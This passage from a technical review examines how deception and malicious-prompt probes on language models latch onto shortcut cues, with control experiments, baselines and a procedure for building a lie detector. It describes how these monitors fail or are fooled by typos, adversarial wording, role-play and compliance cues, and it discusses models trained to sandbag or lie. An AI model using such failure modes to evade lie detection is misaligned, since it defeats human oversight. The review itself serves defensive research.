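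Their other results are more informative, though none settles the question. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options can't fully explain its accuracy. (A probe that used only the number of options should be right two thirds of the time, because it could identify every abductive question and would have to guess only between the other two types, but the paper reports one third.) They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of each type, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. This suggests that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks, but similarity to a short description is a crude measure. A better test would use different types of reasoning from the same benchmark, as Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

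Adding a harmless version of a suspected cue can be a more precise control. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines probes that detect malicious instructions planted where a computer-using AI agent will read them. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 for instructions displayed on the screen, but only 0.705 for those in the web page's code and 0.771 for those in a tool's output. Tests with harmless overlays that looked similar, and a baseline using four metadata values, suggested that the 0.998 could reflect the extra text on the screen rather than its malicious content. The test set held only 20 of the agent's runs, so the exact scores matter less than the design, which adds the cue without the malicious content.

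### Removing the keywords or the harm

A probe for malicious requests can learn to detect words like "bomb" instead of malicious intent, because harmful requests tend to contain such words. To test whether it has, researchers can remove the keywords from a request while keeping its intent, or remove the intent while keeping the rest of the sentence.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then tested them on versions of the harmful requests with the harmful intent removed. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar and length, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. With requests from AdvBench, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on the original data but classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions as harmless. That rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless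 versions to change their sentence structure. Other models and datasets showed the same pattern, with 8% to 37% of the harmless versions classified correctly before paraphrasing.

This is good evidence that sentence structure alone can trigger the probes, because no harmful content remained. The paraphrases are harder to interpret because they were all harmless, so a probe that classified every paraphrase as harmless would have scored 100%. Paraphrasing harmful requests in the same way would show whether the probe still detects them. Individual words also triggered the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

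*The Illusion of Intent* describes the opposite edit, removing the words that best predict malicious intent. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models. The paper interprets this as reliance on keywords, and the probes must have relied on them heavily. But a probe with no information left should score 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the activations still separated malicious prompts from benign ones.

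A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose trigger words add 3 to the score of a malicious prompt, its other features subtract 1, and a benign prompt scores 0:

| Prompt | Score before deletion | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 |

The AUROC falls from 1 to 0, but a new probe trained on the edited prompts would only need to reverse the sign to score 1. Training hadn't corrected the wrong sign because the trigger words outweighed it. The new probe might not detect intent either. If deletion leaves ungrammatical gaps mainly in malicious prompts, the probe can use those gaps as a cue.

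*The Illusion of Intent* therefore also uses pairs of malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. These pairs avoid the gaps, and training on them made probes more robust in a small pilot study.

Probes don't always depend on keywords. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a request requires, and tests them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the relevant property right 79% of the time, compared with 62% for two text-only classifiers, one using short word sequences and the other using sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning produced by another model).

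### What the text alone can predict

A text-only classifier like Garg's requires no edits, so it can't create unnatural inputs. But a high score shows only that the label can be predicted from the text. Wang and colleagues' word-sequence classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate, often nearly as good as the probes, but this alone would not have shown what the probes had learned.

The comparison is most useful for claims about when or where information appears. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Qwen3-8B can make this decision with or without writing out its reasoning. The paper examined whether the decision is present in the activations before the reasoning starts.

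In their mixed dataset, probes could use the type of scenario as a shortcut, because the moments when the assistant should speak came from specially constructed scenarios and many of the silent moments came from ordinary dialogue. They therefore trained and tested probes within one family of scenarios at a time, and compared them with a classifier that read only the prompt. The table shows AUROC for predicting the decision whether to speak.

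| Model | Prompt text only | Probe before reasoning | Probe after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before deciding | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned to decide directly | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

For the reasoning model, the probe is hardly better than the text classifier before reasoning begins. The control therefore undermines the claim that this model has already decided by then, but not the claim that its decision is present after reasoning. The probe's score also stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until at least three quarters of the way through the reasoning. The second row shows that the method can find an early decision when there is one.

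The 0.976 should be compared with a text classifier that is given the reasoning as well as the prompt. The one used here was given only the prompt. When the model writes in its reasoning that the assistant should correct a mistaken deadline, the decision is already in the text, so a classifier given that text might score about as well as the probe. The early result is also specific to the short, three-line contexts in this test. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal before the reasoning began, and the text classifier couldn't account for it.

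### The baseline adds noise

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score removes some bias, but both scores are estimates. If P is the probe's score and B is the baseline's,

Var(P − B) = Var(P) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(P, B)

The difference between the probe's score and the text classifier's score is noisier than the probe's score alone, unless the two errors are strongly correlated. Mendi and Bent report 0.664 ± 0.034 for the probe before reasoning and 0.631 ± 0.053 for the text classifier. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.033 would have a standard deviation of about 0.063. Testing both classifiers on the same examples usually makes their errors positively correlated, which reduces the noise in the difference, but the uncertainty should still be calculated for the difference.

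In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) shows that subtracting the score of a text-only classifier can produce false alarms when that classifier fits poorly. He was testing whether probes can tell benchmark questions that a model saw in training from questions it didn't see. In simulations where the model had seen none of the questions, he subtracted the text classifier's score from the probe's and tested whether the probe was better. The test was designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time, but it raised them 3% of the time when the text classifier used 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. With more features and the same few hundred examples, the text classifier fitted less well and its score fell from 0.652 to 0.570, which made the unchanged probe look better by comparison.

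So Braun instead tested how accuracy changes from layer to layer. A text classifier's score is the same for every layer, so it cancels out. Surface differences can still be easier to detect at some layers than at others, and he estimated this effect with a placebo. He split questions the model had not seen into two groups with different surface features, measured how well probes separated the groups at each layer, and subtracted the result.

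He applied the method to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on questions from the PIQA benchmark, either 7 or 50 times. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence. Oddly, the model in that test had been trained on the questions 7 times, while neither test with 50 repetitions was significant.

The placebo result depended on how Braun happened to split the unseen questions. Over eight random splits, its standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the distribution he had used to calculate the p-value. Including this variation makes the total standard deviation

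√(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65

times as large. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.43 standard deviations above zero, and 2.43 / 1.65 is about 1.47, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. Braun's own calculation gave 0.0745, and he withdrew the finding. The correction had addressed a real bias, but its own uncertainty was larger than that of the result it corrected.

### Three explanations for a lower score

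Suppose a lie detector's AUROC falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when a researcher deletes the pressure prompt. The probe may have learned to detect the prompt itself, which was a nuisance cue. The model may have formed its intention to lie based on the prompt, so that deleting the prompt also removed the intention. Or the intention may still be there, but the probe no longer works because the edited conversation is unlike its training data.

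To help separate these explanations, the researcher can also have the model answer again without the prompt, make an irrelevant edit of the same size, and train a new probe on edited conversations.

| Explanation | Does the model still lie as often? | Does an irrelevant edit lower the score as much? | Does a new probe do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt was a nuisance cue | Yes | No | Only if the model also represents lying |
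| The model used the prompt to decide | No | No | Little |
| The edited text is outside the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More than one explanation can be partly right, so the size of each effect matters. A new probe can also rely on a new shortcut, such as ungrammatical gaps, so it needs its own text-only baseline.

It is easy to forget to compare an edit with an irrelevant one. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the model's reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disrupting the format, so the first result alone would have overstated how much the decisions depended on the reasoning. When they allowed for this, the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect.

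Edits that remove nothing can also make a probe less accurate. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, and a judge model rated the user's intent as unchanged in 95% of the cases it checked. They tested a probe for malicious prompts that reads Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the message. At a 1% false alarm rate, the errors lowered the share of malicious prompts it caught from 97.4% to 85.4%. Training on messages with such errors reduced this loss from 12 percentage points to 3.7. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there reduced it to 0.6. A typing error mostly changes the activations at the affected token and the tokens just after it.

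AUROC fell by only half a point in that experiment, so such small disturbances can't explain losses of 8 to 38 points. But deleting a system prompt or a page of reasoning is a much larger change. When David and colleagues tested probes on a dataset left out of training, without any typing errors, the average AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. A change of dataset can therefore lower a probe's AUROC by 8 to 19 points without anyone deleting evidence, though some of that loss may come from shortcuts that work only in the training datasets.

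Researchers can also look for shortcuts without editing the input. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a probe's prediction back to the tokens that contributed most to it. For the relation "crosses", as in a bridge that crosses a river, these tokens included both "crosses" and "bridge". Across relations, the influential tokens only weakly matched each relation's most characteristic words, which suggests that keywords contributed to the predictions but were not their main basis. Because the text is unedited, the result can't be due to unfamiliar input. However, this method can't show whether an influential word was a shortcut or the evidence the model itself used.

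Adding text can also make a change in a probe's score hard to interpret. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests a lie probe on models trained to have hidden goals, including a model that deliberately underperforms in maths. When researchers asked this model about its goal with nothing else in the conversation, the probe's AUROC on the model's denials was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained a maths question and the model's answer, even though the probe could not read the model's reasoning. The earlier turn may have made the hidden goal more active in the model, or the probe may have responded to a bad answer in the text. Testing a text-only classifier with and without the extra turn would help distinguish these explanations. If the classifier's AUROC rose just as much, the probe's higher AUROC would be weak evidence that it had detected the goal.

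The most useful extra measurement differs between Boxo and colleagues' two experiments. If a model sandbags because its system prompt tells it to, deleting the prompt from its input may remove the behaviour, so researchers need to measure how often it still sandbags without the prompt. The models trained to sandbag silently don't have this problem, because nothing that causes their sandbagging has been deleted. For these models, researchers could train a new probe on some of a model's answers and test it on the rest. If the AUROC stayed near 0.51 with enough examples, a linear probe could not detect the sandbagging in those activations. If it rose well above that, and above a text-only baseline, the activations contained the information and the original probe had learned to detect something else.

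## Building and stress-testing the training set of a lie detector

Most published lie detectors are linear probes, so they differ mainly in their training data. Each training set holds some cues fixed and leaves others that predict the label. A leftover cue does little harm as long as it also accompanies lying in the test data. Researchers can find such a cue only by testing the probe on examples where the cue doesn't accompany lying.

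### Three ways to arrange lies and cues

One common design pairs the same text with opposite instructions. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues placed the same true statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would have removed the difference they were looking for, so they reversed the sign of every second one. If each difference is roughly d, the list becomes d, −d, d, −d, which averages zero and varies mainly along d.

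In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same contrast to train a supervised detector, the Apollo probe, a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came before the statement. Natarajan and colleagues explain that its training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so they might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. Both classes contain identical text, so the label can't be predicted from the text's topic, wording or truth, though the instruction predicts it perfectly. None of the examples is a lie the model chose to tell.

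Jayabahu gives a formula for how closely such a label matches actual lying. If a model lies at a rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, and the two instructions are equally common, the labels "deceptive instruction" and "lie" agree in a share

½ [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases. The share reaches 100% only if the model never lies under the honest instruction and always lies under the deceptive one. In that case, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, no amount of data of this kind can show which of the two a probe detects. He also tested whether instruction probes could tell which answers were lies when the instruction was always deceptive. The two comparisons with enough data gave AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080.

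Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built a role-play training set. Each scenario gives a character a concrete reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the label depends on whether the model's reply is deceptive. The scenarios contain no explicit order to lie, but the character's incentive still helps predict the label.

The third design pairs a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same prompt. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 such pairs. In one example, the system prompt tells an entertainment app's assistant that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer then asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer reports the incident and the other denies it.

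In DolusChat, the label can't be predicted from the prompt or the question, but it can be predicted from the wording of the answer. Language models wrote the answers, and Cundy and Gleave found that their detector relied partly on syntax, so adversarial wording could fool it. They also count an answer as deceptive only if the earlier context directly contradicts it. A probe could learn to detect that contradiction, which would be little help in catching a lie about something the prompt doesn't mention.

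| Design | What predicts the label | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions | The instruction | The text of the answer |
| Role-play | The character's incentive and the content of the reply | The role-play format, without an order to lie |
| DolusChat | Contradiction of the prompt, and perhaps wording | The system prompt and the question |

### Fifteen characters who reject the facts

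Von Klinski and colleagues tested all three designs on role-playing models. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters: five present-day types, such as astrologers; five fictional characters, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five historical characters, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the character without dictating any answers. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 answers.

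The dataset includes a question only if all three models answered it correctly as assistants and clearly contradicted that answer in character. It therefore contains no hedged or half-hearted role-play, which might be harder to classify.

The researchers then tested eight published probes and a version of one that they had adapted to chat. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone predicted the label. In the shared-persona test, they pasted both answers after the character's prompt, and in a control, they pasted both after the assistant prompt. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the 15 characters.

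| Training data | Original prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Both after the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Opposite instructions, Apollo | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Follow-up question, Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

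The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes did worse than guessing in the shared-persona test. The probe trained on DolusChat, the only published training set in the table that keeps the whole prompt fixed, lost almost no performance.

### Why the scores fell

The falling scores may not reflect only how much each probe relied on the prompt, because the shared-persona test also changes whether an answer fits its prompt. An answer fits if it is the one the model would give after that prompt.

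| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant prompt | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Character's prompt | Doesn't fit | Fits |

True and false answers both fit the original prompts. Only the false answers fit the character's prompt, so a probe that treats fit as a sign of honesty rates them as more honest than the true ones. With the assistant prompt, the same probe ranks the answers correctly. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.328 in one shared test and 0.991 in the other, and losing the prompt cue can't explain that difference because the prompt is constant within each test.

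A rough calculation can separate the cues. Suppose that a probe's score is the sum of a part that depends on truth (t), a part that depends on the prompt (p) and a part that depends on fit (f), plus normally distributed noise. Positive values mean that the probe treats truth, the assistant prompt or fit as a sign of honesty. In suitable units, the three AUROCs are then

original prompts: Φ(t + p)

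both after the character's prompt: Φ(t − f)

both after the assistant prompt: Φ(t + f)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Converting the two shared-prompt scores with the inverse of Φ and averaging them gives t, and the other two values follow.

| Training data | Truth | Prompt | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions, principal component | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Opposite instructions, Apollo | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
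| Role-play | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Follow-up question, Did-You-Lie | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| DolusChat | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| The researchers' new probe | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The prompt has the largest weight in both probes trained on opposite instructions, as we might expect from their training data. In the Did-You-Lie probe, fit has a larger weight than truth. These weights are only estimates, because three weights can always reproduce three scores, so no score is left to check the model against. The AUROCs are also averages over characters.

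An answer that fits is more likely under the model's own probabilities, complies with the prompt, and agrees with whatever the character believes, but these cues don't always coincide. With the original prompts, both kinds of answer fit, but the true answer still had the higher likelihood in 83.1% of pairs.

### Whose belief counts as the truth

The calculation can't distinguish a probe that responds to fit from one that detects a belief the role-play has changed. If the model really represents the Earth as flat while in character, a perfect detector of its current beliefs would call "the Earth is round" a lie. That detector would score 0 in the shared-persona test and 1 with the assistant prompt.

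Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a lie as an answer that contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant when it has no reason to lie. A model playing a flat-earther is therefore lying when it says the Earth is flat, even if the character sincerely believes it. The researchers chose this definition because the user sees the same falsehood whatever caused it.

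This definition suits a monitor that should flag false content, but it is less suitable for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is saying something it currently believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues define lying in the auditor's sense, and they warn that role-play prompts in their own test data may make a model sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case some of the "lies" in that data would not be lies by their definition.

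The new probe's score of 0.976 shows that the activations still contain information about the assistant's answer when the model is in character, but they could also represent the character's belief. The probe did worst on characters from fiction. For the British wizard from *Harry Potter*, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 in the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world.

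### Reversing one cue at a time

Von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests to find out which cues the probes use. In each test, one particular cue always indicates the opposite of the truth.

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, it gives almost all its probability to the wrong answer.
- **A character's belief.** The system prompt introduces Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer is 42.
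- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and a wrong one as [11]. Other examples ask for round brackets, so the shape of the bracket can't give away the label.

| Training data, Llama 3.3 70B | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions, principal component | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
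| Opposite instructions, Apollo | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the published probes in the table fail the compliance test, so they seem to treat disobedience as a sign of lying. This is plausible because developers train models to be honest and to follow instructions, and a lie usually breaks a rule.

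But compliance doesn't explain which probes fail at role-play. The DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score in the table, yet its performance hardly changed in the shared-persona test. The Did-You-Lie probe's performance collapsed in that test, even though its compliance score is slightly better. Compliance scores also vary between models; the DolusChat probe scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. A test based on brackets may be too narrow to measure obedience.

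The Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4 is the clearest sign that something is missing. It scored at least 0.990 in all three tests and 1.000 on role-play with the original prompts. But it scored 0.171 in the shared-persona test, so it ranked a true answer as the more likely lie about 83% of the time. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other cues they haven't identified.

One possible explanation is the follow-up question about lying, which the model answers while still prompted to play the character. A conspiracy theorist who has apparently just said that the Moon landing was real might well answer "yes". In the probe's training data, every "yes" follows a lie. Checking how often the model said "yes" after each kind of answer would test this.

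### Adding the missing examples

A dataset of ordinary facts contains no true answers that disobey an instruction, and dropping or reweighting examples can't add them. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added examples that reverse the usual cues, so that the true answer disobeys the instruction and the false one obeys it. In one, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled deceptive. The models gave more than 99% of the probability to the false answer, so the true answer in these examples is also the unlikely one.

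They make up a third of the new probe's training data. The rest are affirmative and negated statements that follow a request to state a fact, so the true statements are the ones that comply. Compliance therefore still agrees with truth in two thirds of the examples. By the formula for affirmative and negated statements, a probe built from class averages would give compliance a weight of 2 × 2/3 − 1, or a third of what it was before. Logistic regression can do better because only truth predicts every label correctly, so it doesn't need perfect balance.

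The new examples weren't the only improvement. The table starts with a published truth probe and shows the effect of each change on Llama.

| Probe | Original prompts | Shared-persona test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Same, using the end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Same, with statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
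| Same, with the disobedient true answers | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain in the role-play tests came from using a different token. The added examples helped more on Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe scored 0.215 in the shared-persona test and the final probe scored 0.988.

The new probe's perfect scores in the three cue tests are weaker evidence than they look, as the researchers acknowledge, because they designed the training data to remove those cues. The scores are somewhat more convincing because the researchers trained the probe on orders to say "yes" or "no" and tested it with brackets. The role-play results are more persuasive, although true answers disobey the prompt there too. The researchers didn't test the probe on models trained to lie, where other detectors have done badly.

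Jayabahu gives a starker example of the effect of a missing cell. He trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are therefore the same in every conversation with an ally. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. After he added labelled examples with rivals, a new probe scored 1.000.

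The model still held information about the truth, though the low score could have suggested otherwise. The original probe was detecting something much closer to the answer the model was about to give. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the second probe also had about twice as many examples. The prompt in this game also states the secret bit, so the second probe may only be detecting a retained copy of it.

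Collecting labelled examples of a model lying to its rivals also requires someone to have already caught it lying. Pasted answers avoid this problem because a researcher can write them for any model. But the model didn't choose these answers, so a detector trained on them may miss whatever happens when a model decides to lie.

### One detector or several

Adding examples may never be enough if different kinds of deception have little in common. Natarajan and colleagues argue for matching the detector to the kind of deception an organisation is worried about. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B.

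| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard pair of instructions for all datasets | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because choosing the highest of many scores also selects for luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked how much of the gain was real by splitting each dataset in half. The best specialised probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of the splits, compared with 6% by chance. They then generated new examples of each kind of deception. On these, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds (3 expected by chance) and beat the standard probe for 12.

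So specialisation helps, but some of the 16 probes overlap in what they detect. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97.

Leftover cues may also explain some of the apparent need for specialist probes. In one MASK example, the prompt tells the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asks about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies didn't. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would be the same problem as in the shared-persona test, and adding true answers that go against the prompt might solve it without a separate detector.

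However, added examples don't always help beyond the cases they cover. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe often flagged fiction as deceptive. Adding fiction to the training data, labeled as honest, can correct this. But a similar detector for Mistral-7B that had learned to ignore fiction still flagged correct answers to reasoning questions.

Changes in writing style have been easier to handle. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models. Their AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data, but performance collapsed when the style changed. Training on several styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not in the training data. A probe that has learned to ignore a few styles can probably ignore others, whereas fiction and arithmetic have less in common than styles do. The paper also found that probes transferred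 poorly between domains of deception, so a training set with varied styles still needs varied kinds of lies.

It may also be possible to improve a detector without adding examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play and tested them on other kinds of deception. They kept the 100 main directions of variation in the training activations and looked for a small subset that would transfer better.

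| Directions the probe could use | Report about insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Best subset found with labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

All of these probes learned their weights from role-play alone. The last row shows that the role-play activations contained directions that would have transferred well. Ordinary training didn't isolate them because they predicted the training labels no better than directions specific to role-play did. The directions with the largest weights in the ordinary probe transferred no better than the full set.

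For the middle row, a language model described the examples at each end of every direction and rated how likely the contrast was to apply elsewhere. This needed no target data and closed 78% of the gap on insider trading, but only 25% on underperformance. The method has been tried on only one model and one training set, so it's too early to rely on it. It could still help a researcher notice cues, because the descriptions show what each direction responds to.

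These results don't show whether a general lie detector is possible. For now, a specialised detector seems better for an organisation that knows which lies it is worried about and can collect examples of them. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden aim can't know in advance which specialised detector to use, so a broad training set that separates truth from as many other cues as possible is more useful.

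### A procedure for a new detector

A company that wants to monitor its customer-service assistant for lies could start by listing the cues in its data that might predict the label. The list below is far from complete, but each cue has misled at least one published probe.

| Cue | Usual pattern | Examples to add |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure or instructions to deceive | Lies follow them | Honest answers under pressure, lies without it |
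| Compliance | Honest answers comply | True answers that disobey the prompt |
| Likelihood | True answers are more likely | True answers that the context makes unlikely |
| Negation | Most statements are affirmative | True and false statements with "not" |
| Writing style | All the answers sound alike | Lies and honest answers in several styles |
| Type of task | Honest answers state facts | Fiction, code and reasoning without deception |

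The next step is to fill some of the missing cells. For a linear probe, the training set needs only enough exceptions that no weighted combination of the cues can reproduce the labels. Six yes/no cues and a yes/no label make 2⁷ = 128 cells, so covering them all with 50 examples each would take 6,400 examples, some of them nearly impossible to write. One set of examples can reverse several cues at once, as the orders to say "no" reverse both compliance and likelihood.

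Some cues are easier to randomise than to balance. In Jayabahu's game, the model answers with one of two letters. Jayabahu randomises the pair, and which letter means 1, on every trial, so the letter has almost no correlation with the expected answer and he doesn't need to write special examples.

The company should then test the probe with each cue reversed, using a different kind of example from those in training. If the probe fails and the company adds similar examples to the training data, it needs a new test. Testing each cue in both directions is also worthwhile, because the Did-You-Lie probe's score of 0.991 with the assistant prompt would have looked excellent by itself.

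The probe has to stay the same throughout these tests. Jayabahu compared 14 prompts that encouraged Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals to different degrees. When he trained a new probe for each prompt, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them, so most of the variation came from the retraining. A check on honest conversations wouldn't have revealed this. For one prompt, both probes classified every conversation with an ally correctly, but on conversations with a rival, the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986.

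Finally, the company should test the detector on conversations in their natural proportions. A contextual cue may legitimately help here, but how much depends on how common it is. In the 1,000 answers used throughout, half the prompts applied pressure, and the prompt alone had an AUROC of 0.85. If only 2% of real conversations involve pressure and the lying rates stay at 80% with pressure and 10% without, then 100,000 answers contain 1,600 lies under pressure and 9,800 without it. Flagging every answer given under pressure would then catch only 14% of the lies, and the prompt alone would have an AUROC of about 0.57.

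The company can use the cue without training the probe on it. If the probe learned from balanced data and its scores mean the same thing under both prompts, the company can multiply the probe's odds by the odds of a lie under that prompt. From the known lying rates, these are 4 to 1 under pressure and 1 to 9 under the neutral prompt. If the probe rates an answer as 70% likely to be a lie, the odds are 7 to 3, and the probability rises to 90% under pressure or falls to 21% under the neutral prompt. If the assistant later becomes more honest under pressure, the company only has to change the lying rate.

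No published study seems to have tested a lie detector in this way. The nearest practice is to set the threshold on ordinary chat, which is easy to do wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the answers, although the detector scores whole answers. When they set it from whole answers, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive ones. Ordinary chat may also differ from a company's traffic, so the threshold should come from a sample of the conversations that the detector will monitor.
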